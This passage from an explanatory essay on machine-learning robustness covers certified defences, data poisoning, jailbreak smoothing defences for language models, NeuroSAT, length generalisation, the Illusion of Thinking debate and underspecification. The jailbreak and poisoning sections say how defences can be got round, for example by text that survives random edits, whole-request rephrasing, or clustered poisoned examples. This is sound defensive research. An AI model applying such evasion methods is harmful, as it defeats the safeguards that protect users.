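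More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a network with $\sigma = 0.25$ scored 67% on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it scored 44% on unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3. The networks had to train on noisy images, because ordinary training data contains almost nothing like them.

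Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and the researchers certified 500 images instead of the whole test set. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. But with so few copies, the vote was too close on 12% of images, and the system gave no answer for them. An attacker could alter images to bring the vote close to a tie, which wouldn't produce wrong answers but could leave the system unable to answer often enough to be useful.

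### Certified accuracy in 2026

A newer family of networks provides a certificate with every answer, at the cost of running the network once. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its scores never change by more than $L$ times the change in the input, with both measured by $\ell_2$ length. If the top score leads the next one by $M$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can reverse their order. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.4, the radius is about 0.28, or 72/255.

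Networks made of standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, unless they use the attention layers found in language models. The easiest way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of all the layers, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give an upper bound of 1,024, which makes the certified radius almost zero. Designers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it. They also train the network to score the correct class well above the others, because a certificate with a tiny radius is useless.

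These restrictions used to keep such networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters by updating the orthogonal matrices directly, and reported the best results so far for this family.

| Method and dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
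| Same network | 92.7% | 72/255 | 68.6% |
| Same network | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt trained for a larger radius, ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| Randomized smoothing (2019), ImageNet | 57% | 1 | 37% |

The last two rows show that randomized smoothing from 2019 still certifies more ImageNet images at a radius of 1 than the best network of the newer family. LipNeXt is faster, however, and its guarantee has no sampling error. Results on ImageNet also kept improving with model size, so larger models may improve on the 2026 figures.

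Both methods lose a lot of ordinary accuracy on difficult images. The best ordinary ImageNet model scores about 91%, while LipNeXt scores 57%. On CIFAR-10, the loss is about 7 points.

The gap between certified and tested robustness is harder to measure, because the records use different threat models. The 75% at the top of RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list is for changes of up to 8 steps in every colour value. Such a change can have an $\ell_2$ length of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$ steps, or 443/255, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 rows above, 108/255. That radius guarantees safety against changes of up to just under 2 steps in every value. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius, 55.8%, is thus about 20 points lower than the tested record, for per-value changes a quarter of the size.

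This comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage because it was not trained for that kind of change. But *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting $\ell_2$ guarantees from smoothing in this way gives state-of-the-art certificates for per-value limits, so the conversion is more than a convenient approximation. Part of the gap also arises because a certified network is usually more robust than its proof can show, and part because the most robust networks usually cannot be certified.

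Whether the proof is worth that loss depends on how well people have tested the alternative. Years of attacks on adversarially trained networks have lowered their scores very little, so an engineer has some reason to trust them. For a new kind of defence with no such record, the failures of 2018 and 2020 are a good argument for demanding a certificate.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before training by adding false examples to the data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on what remains. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and may add $\epsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one.

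Trying out attacks would not settle how much harm is possible, so the researchers derived a limit. Let $F$ be the set of examples that the outlier filter lets through. For any model $f$, the average training loss after the attack can be no more than

$$\hat R_{\text{clean}}(f) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(f(x), y).$$

This is because the defender picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. The chosen model's total loss is therefore no higher than that of $f$, and the attacker can raise the loss of $f$ most by repeating the permitted example on which it has the highest loss. If some model has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every permitted example, then 30% poison can raise the total to at most 0.09. An algorithm searches for the model with the lowest limit by repeatedly finding the permitted example with the highest loss and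 adjusting the model to it. The examples it finds form an attack, so the search gives both an upper and a lower bound on the loss that the worst attack can cause.

The filter discarded examples too far from the centre of their class. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no tested attack with 30% poisoned data pushed the error above 4%, and the certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to poison. Adding 750 false reviews to 25,000 real ones (3%) raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews were represented by about 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gave the attacker many ways to get past the filter.

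Those results depend on the defender knowing the true centre of each class, which nobody does in practice. When the defender estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could move them and so change what the filter accepted. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, although both tasks remained safe with up to 5% poison. The limits are also approximate, because they depend on training loss being close to test loss and on the filter doing little harm when it discards some clean examples. They don't hold for neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues meant them for comparing defences during design, because the calculation needs clean data that a deployed system would not have.

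*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how Koh and colleagues later evaded outlier filters by placing poisoned examples close to one another. Another defense is randomized smoothing, which *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies to training labels to certify predictions against an attacker who flips some of those labels.

### Certificates for language models

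The Lipschitz approach is hard to apply to large language models. Their attention layers, which let each word influence the others, multiply the input by itself, so no single constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Researchers have built attention layers that avoid this problem, but Brau and colleagues know of no network built with them that has certificates comparable to those for images.

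Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, has mostly used smoothing instead. A defence called SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. If each copy has a probability $\alpha$ of resisting the jailbreak, the probability that at least half of them resist is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

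With ten copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, this is 99.4%. But $\alpha$ is hard to know for an attack that nobody has seen. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero. It proposes a guarantee that allows for some chance that the attack still succeeds. This is more realistic, but it still depends on how known attacks behave, and an attacker could look for text that survives the random edits. The image certificates, by contrast, hold for every change within the limit.

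*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker may alter. Its method makes copies of the prompt that keep the fixed instructions intact but delete random parts of the user's text. Suppose that text has 100 tokens, each copy keeps five, and the attacker may alter any five. About 77% of copies will contain none of the altered tokens, so the attack can change at most 23% of the votes. If the model would refuse at least 74% of the copies without the attack, it is guaranteed to refuse a majority of them under attack.

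However, a model can understand little from five tokens out of 100. If each copy keeps 20 instead, only 32% of copies contain no altered tokens, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model to cope with missing text. On Llama-3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a result from testing known attacks and is not part of the proof.

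*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for any language model, including those whose weights are secret. A defense that votes over responses needs a way to decide which are harmful, and automated judges often get the doubtful cases wrong. Certificates that cover only a few altered tokens face a larger obstacle, because many jailbreaks rephrase the whole request and so change nearly every token.

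## Can a model solve problems larger than any it was trained on?

A robustness certificate covers only small changes to an input, but Liang also wanted models that extrapolate beyond their training data. Researchers can test this by training a model on small problems and testing it on larger ones with the same rules. This is convenient because a program can generate the problems and check the answers. Liang's example was NeuroSAT, a network trained on logic problems with up to 40 variables that could solve some with 200.

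### How NeuroSAT learned from yes-or-no labels

A Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Here is a formula with two clauses:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Making $x_2$ true satisfies both clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a third clause, $\lnot x_2$, would make it unsatisfiable, because $x_2$ would have to be false, and $x_1$ would then have to be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the second. If the third clause were $x_2$ instead, the formula would still be satisfiable.

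Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, made their training problems in much the same way. A program added random clauses to a formula until a conventional solver found it unsatisfiable. Negating one variable in the last clause gave a satisfiable twin. A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses and about 1,000 mentions of variables, and the twins differ in only one mention. A network therefore can't tell them apart by a crude statistic such as the number of clauses. The only label was whether each formula was satisfiable, so the network never saw a solution.

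NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation, so the two-clause formula has six nodes. Each node holds a list of 128 numbers. In every round, each clause node adds up messages from the variable nodes it is connected to and updates its numbers. Each variable node then does the same with messages from its clauses and its negation. After 26 rounds, the model computes a vote from each variable node's numbers, and the average vote gives the answer.

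The clause nodes share one set of learned weights and the variable nodes share another, so the network can run on a formula of any size for any number of rounds. The design also ensures that renaming the variables or reordering the clauses never changes the answer. In the abstract of his MIT talk, Liang presented the network as an example of how learning with little supervision can encourage better built-in assumptions. A standard sequence-reading network, which lacks these assumptions, couldn't beat 50% even on its own training problems.

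### More rounds for larger problems

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new problems with 40 variables. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable problems but only 73% of the satisfiable ones, so most of its mistakes were on satisfiable problems.

Selsam and colleagues could usually read a solution from the network's state. At first the votes lean weakly towards "unsatisfiable". When the network succeeds on a satisfiable problem, the votes switch abruptly to a confident "satisfiable", and the variable nodes' numbers form two clusters, one for true and one for false. The clusters aren't labelled, so the researchers tried both assignments. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the formula, without trusting the network.

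| Satisfiable test problems | Rounds | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 variables, same kind as in training | 26 | 70% |
| 200 variables | 26 | under 10% |
| 200 variables | about 104 | 25% |
| Puzzles about small graphs | 512 | 85% |

A problem with 200 variables has $2^{160}$ times as many possible assignments as one with 40. NeuroSAT solved far more 200-variable problems when it ran for four times as many rounds as in training, so it had learned a search procedure that could keep making progress beyond the number of rounds used in training.

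The graph puzzles test a change in structure more than a change in size. In one kind, the task is to decide whether a few colours are enough to colour a graph's nodes so that no two connected nodes match. The graphs had only ten nodes on average, so the usual encoding of a five-colour puzzle has about 50 variables, although the formulas averaged more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable problems. Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing algorithm, solved none of these puzzles on its own, so NeuroSAT had probably not just rediscovered it.

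The same design could get a perfect test score without learning such a general procedure. Selsam and colleagues trained it on another dataset, where each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This network scored 100% on held-out problems by recognising those contradictions, and the researchers didn't expect it to recognise others. NeuroSAT scored only 85% on its own test but had learned a procedure that worked on new kinds of problem.

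NeuroSAT was much weaker than conventional solvers, which handle practical problems with millions of variables. It failed on three quarters of the satisfiable 200-variable problems, and when a formula had no solution, it kept searching and couldn't prove that none existed. Selsam and colleagues saw no obvious way for it to overtake conventional solvers. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later network that proposes an assignment at each step, measures how well that assignment satisfies the formula and uses the result to choose the next one. On every task, it did better than the neural network it was compared with.

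Repeated rounds also help in newer networks. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tests small networks that solve hard Sudoku puzzles by alternating deduction with guesses. A network that applied its four layers once per step solved 48% of the puzzles, while one that applied the same layers 16 times solved 99.9%. With four times the looping network's training computation, the single-pass network reached only 96.6%. A 16-layer network without loops reached 99.7%, so the benefit seems to come from many successive steps of computation, which loops provide without extra weights. The training and test puzzles are the same size, so this result explains how a network might extrapolate but doesn't show that it does.

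### Longer commands and longer sums

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, usually have a fixed number of layers, so they can't do more rounds of computation on a longer problem unless they write out intermediate steps. Length generalisation, or staying correct on inputs longer than any in training, has been difficult for both transformers and the recurrent networks that came before them.

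In Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's SCAN benchmark, published in 2018, a network translates commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps. "Jump around left" becomes a left turn and a jump, repeated four times, for eight actions. "Jump around left thrice" therefore takes 24, and joining two commands of that length gives 48, the most in the benchmark. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that use the same words but take 24 to 48. Their best network got about 21% right, although networks scored above 99% when the commands were split at random between training and testing.

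Addition shows why transformers have difficulty with problems longer than their training examples. A transformer processes many tokens in parallel and usually relies on a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place. If a model learns a separate encoding for every place, training never adjusts the encodings for places beyond the end of the longest example. An encoding based on the distance between tokens avoids this problem, but a longer sum still contains distances the model has never seen.

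The usual way of writing numbers makes addition harder still. 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. Because the last digits can determine the first digit of the answer, a model that writes from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry. Researchers can also put matching letters before digits of the same place value, as in `a4b9 + a5b0`, so that the model can match letters instead of counting places.

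*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined changes like these with a suitable position encoding. Models trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits could then add 100-digit numbers, but the results depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues had found in 2023 that leaving out the position encoding could work better than using the common kinds. A left-to-right model still gets some information about order without one, because it processes each token using only that token and the ones before it.

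Writing out the steps helps because it divides one long calculation into many short ones. Least-to-most prompting, a 2022 method from Google researchers, shows a language model how to break a command into simpler parts and translate them in turn. With 14 worked examples, an OpenAI model solved at least 99% of SCAN's longer commands, compared with 16% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that how a model divides the work matters as much as whether it writes the work down. However, unlike Lake and Baroni's networks, this model may have seen longer commands in training, because SCAN had been public for years.

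*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a 2024 conjecture by Hattie Zhou and colleagues that a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if the task has a sufficiently simple program in RASP. RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. The conjecture would help explain why changing the format of a sum can make such a difference, since the format changes the program the model needs. But it doesn't guarantee that training will find the simple program.

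### Length generalisation in 2026

Larger models haven't removed the difficulty, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that in many cases neither model size nor the number of training examples is the critical factor. Success varies by problem, for reasons that remain unclear. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it is still hard to get models to generalize reliably to much greater lengths, even with careful tuning of the position encoding and training. Researchers are also still debating whether to use position encodings at all, and *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) is subtitled "why bother with positional encoding?"

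One way to handle larger problems is to split the reasoning into short segments. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the model uses summaries to carry its progress from one segment to the next. The segments stay about as long as those in training, while the total reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer. The paper acknowledges that this is much simpler than handling a longer input in one piece.

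Another way to help a model solve larger problems is to give it an external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) did this with state-space models, an alternative to transformers that compress their input into a fixed amount of memory. With a tool for reading and writing notes, these models could evaluate logical graphs with 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in training. They extrapolated less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk.

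*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs. This resembles a classic result about machines with a finite number of internal states. If two such machines with $m$ and $n$ states agree on all inputs shorter than $m+n$, they agree on every input.

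The theorem gives a condition under which correct answers on short inputs prove that a model will extrapolate, but researchers can rarely check that condition. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2.2 trillion inputs of up to 40 symbols, and a held-out test samples only a few of them. The theorem also applies only to tasks that this kind of transformer can perform exactly. The paper, subtitled "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", also derives bounds for a limited number of examples.

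### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers without access to a commercial model's training data can still increase the size of a puzzle and record where accuracy falls. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) did this with reasoning models. They were dissatisfied with mathematics benchmarks partly because of contamination. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025.

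The study used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap places by sliding or jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
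- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

A program checked every move, and one wrong move counted as failure. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could produce up to 64,000 tokens. The study compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on small puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored almost zero beyond a certain size. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the puzzle barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. *A Knockout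 Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the study as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

But accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. By the same arithmetic as in Liang's 1% argument, if a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it completes $L$ moves with probability $p^L$.

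| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would thus seem to collapse at around eight disks, even though its accuracy on each move hadn't dropped. Apple's data don't fit this explanation perfectly. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in any large puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

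### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days. The language model Claude Opus wrote much of the text. The paper's main objection was that models hit their token limit. Lawsen first assumed that they had to list all their earlier moves at every step, which would exhaust the limit at six or seven disks. Other people pointed out that the models went straight to a final list of moves. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550.

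Lawsen corrected the calculation but kept his conclusion. He argued that models stop early to keep their answers from getting too long, and cited one output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but the moves listed would still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the study. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later reran the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. No output was cut off, and the limit was again roughly seven or eight disks.

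His objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study had counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Each actor always travels with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule, and the solution is 197 repetitive crossings. The number of pairs is therefore a poor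 measure of difficulty unless the boat's capacity and the available strategies stay comparable.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues replied that well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model can pass Lawsen's test by producing the general rule, from memory or otherwise, even if it can't apply that rule hundreds of times without a mistake, as listing the moves requires.

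Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers gave the models the standard recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi, but the pseudocode in their appendix for Checker Jumping tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends. Following it could take far more work than a direct solution, so the lack of improvement on that puzzle doesn't show that models would fail to follow an efficient method.

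### Reruns with newer models

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

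In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) separated planning from execution by giving newer models the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles. They then asked for one move per call and showed the model only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. If these errors are independent, taking the majority of 11 answers reduces the error rate to less than one in 10,000 moves.

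Checker Jumping was harder because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. On some of these, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and tended to give the same wrong answer. If a model makes the same mistake in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over 101 attempts will be wrong about 98% of the time. The difficult moves differed between models, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

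To correct these errors, Pushkin and Abbé asked the model to predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, then combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts, although single-move voting had failed at that size. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed on this puzzle at four of each colour, or 24 moves. The newer models were given the strategy and a program to manage their steps, so the comparison isn't direct, but it does show that the 2025 limit was not fixed for language models.

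In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, with models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning and to collapse abruptly if it was matching patterns. But they also give the formula $p^L$ for the chance of solving a puzzle of $L$ moves when each move is correct with probability $p$. Under this formula, accuracy can collapse abruptly as puzzles grow even if $p$ never changes, so an abrupt drop alone can't distinguish between their two explanations. Their finding that gains on one puzzle didn't carry over to others is better evidence that the models use narrow methods.

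Other tests show how much the decline depends on the model. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow chains of equivalences between up to 144 items. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a non-reasoning model, had its highest error rate, about 22%, at the largest size. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed below 1%, though its errors increased as the chains grew longer.

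*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures accuracy on 200 logic problems of different sizes. Every model did worse as the problems grew, though Gemini 3.1 declined only slightly. On the longest problems, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell below 40%, while Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect. According to the paper, these scores are conditional, so the share of problems a model solves outright may be lower.

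## Is extrapolation a better test than held-out accuracy?

Suppose a program learns from examples in which the output equals the input, and every input is a whole number from 0 to 99. The rules "return x" and "return x modulo 100" (the remainder after dividing x by 100) both fit every training example, and every held-out example from the same range. They differ above 99, where an input of 250 gives 250 under the first rule and 50 under the second. Testing the program on a number above 99 would therefore show which of the two rules it had learned, which held-out examples could not do, however many there were.

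If two rules disagree on a share $\delta$ of the inputs from $P$, their error rates differ by at most $\delta$, and a test of $n$ items has probability $(1-\delta)^n$ of containing no input on which they disagree. If one number in 1,000 is above 99, a 1,000-item test has a 37% chance of containing none. The modulo rule's true accuracy on $P$ is then 99.9%, but its accuracy is zero on a distribution $Q$ that contains only numbers above 99.

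This shows that a model can learn the wrong rule and still score high on held-out data. Experiments are needed to find out whether training often produces wrong rules, and whether those rules fail on inputs anyone cares about.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. A model with the right rule would then score as well as one with the wrong rule, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the procedure returns. The cow and camel example shows a different problem. The background classifier beat the shape classifier on ordinary photographs, so held-out accuracy favoured the wrong rule, and retraining would produce the same fault every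 time.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, so early case counts reveal that difference but not the two numbers behind it. A disease with $\beta = 1.25$ and $D = 1$ grows at 0.25 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 20$. With $R = \beta D$, the share of the population infected at the peak is

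$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R},$$

which is about 2% for the first disease and 53% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program happened to start.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They also ran the final stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, using different seeds and starting weights. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

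| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

On pixelated images, copies of ResNet-50 two standard deviations below and above the average would score about 15% and 24%. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because the corrupted test contains the same photographs as the ordinary one, on which the copies barely differ. A copy's ordinary score was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted images. But how much the copies differ depends heavily on the shift. On ObjectNet, the differences between ResNet-50 copies were larger than chance would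 produce, but too small to matter much to a user.

The effect also appeared in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, and the copies' performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure by swapping gene variants that usually occur together. All had similar accuracy on British patients, but the rank correlation between their performance on those patients and on a "non-British" group was only 0.135.

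Held-out tests can also miss the effects of deliberate choices. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, small models that use a language model's internal values to predict whether its answer is reliable. They scored each probe on a scale where 1 is the best possible score, 0 is chance and negative scores are worse than chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, two probe designs both scored 0.63 when the training and test questions came from the same datasets. When trained on a single dataset from a different task, one scored 0.32 and the other −0.36. The probability the language model gave to its own answer, a measure that needs no training, scored 0.57 in every setting. A held-out test would have ranked this measure below both probes, although it scored well above both after the shift.

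### ImageNetV2

These experiments compare models whose held-out scores are nearly the same. Researchers more often compare models with very different scores, and the evidence for using held-out accuracy is much stronger in those cases.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. The result was ImageNetV2, with 10,000 new images. Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, the influential network from 2012, came 64th on both. For an accuracy given in per cent, a straight line described the relationship well:

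$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A model with 75% on the old test would therefore score about 63% on the new one.

The line's slope is greater than 1, so better models lost less accuracy. AlexNet fell by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. This helps to rule out the explanation that the old scores were too high because researchers had tuned models on the old test set for almost a decade. If that had caused the drop, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found that they could recover the old scores by choosing only the easiest images from their pool.

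Part of that extra difficulty came from a statistical mistake in matching the two sets. Recht and colleagues asked about ten workers whether each image fitted its label, then matched new images to old ones by the share who said yes. If weaker images are more common in the pool, an image that eight out of ten workers accept is more likely to have a true acceptance rate below 80% than above it, so the chosen images are worse than their scores suggest. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that using only five workers' answers per image increased the drop in accuracy from 12% to 14%, as this explanation predicts.

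Scores fell by more than ten points on ImageNetV2, a close replication of the original test, which is evidence against trusting the absolute value of a held-out score. The results do support trusting the ranking of models, but that ranking might have changed on a test that differed more from the original.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on a much wider range of shifts. Liang, who had asked in 2018 for every paper to include a test on a novel distribution or task, was a co-author. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each as a dot, with its accuracy on ordinary held-out data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis.

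They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the same function that gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. On an ordinary axis, the steps from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are the same length, although the first removes a fifth of the errors and the second removes ten elevenths. On a probit axis, their lengths are 0.25 and 1.10. On these axes, the dots often fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every dot is on the line.

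| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another image collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
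| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife tasks come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in real applications. Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more data from the original source usually moved it along the line.

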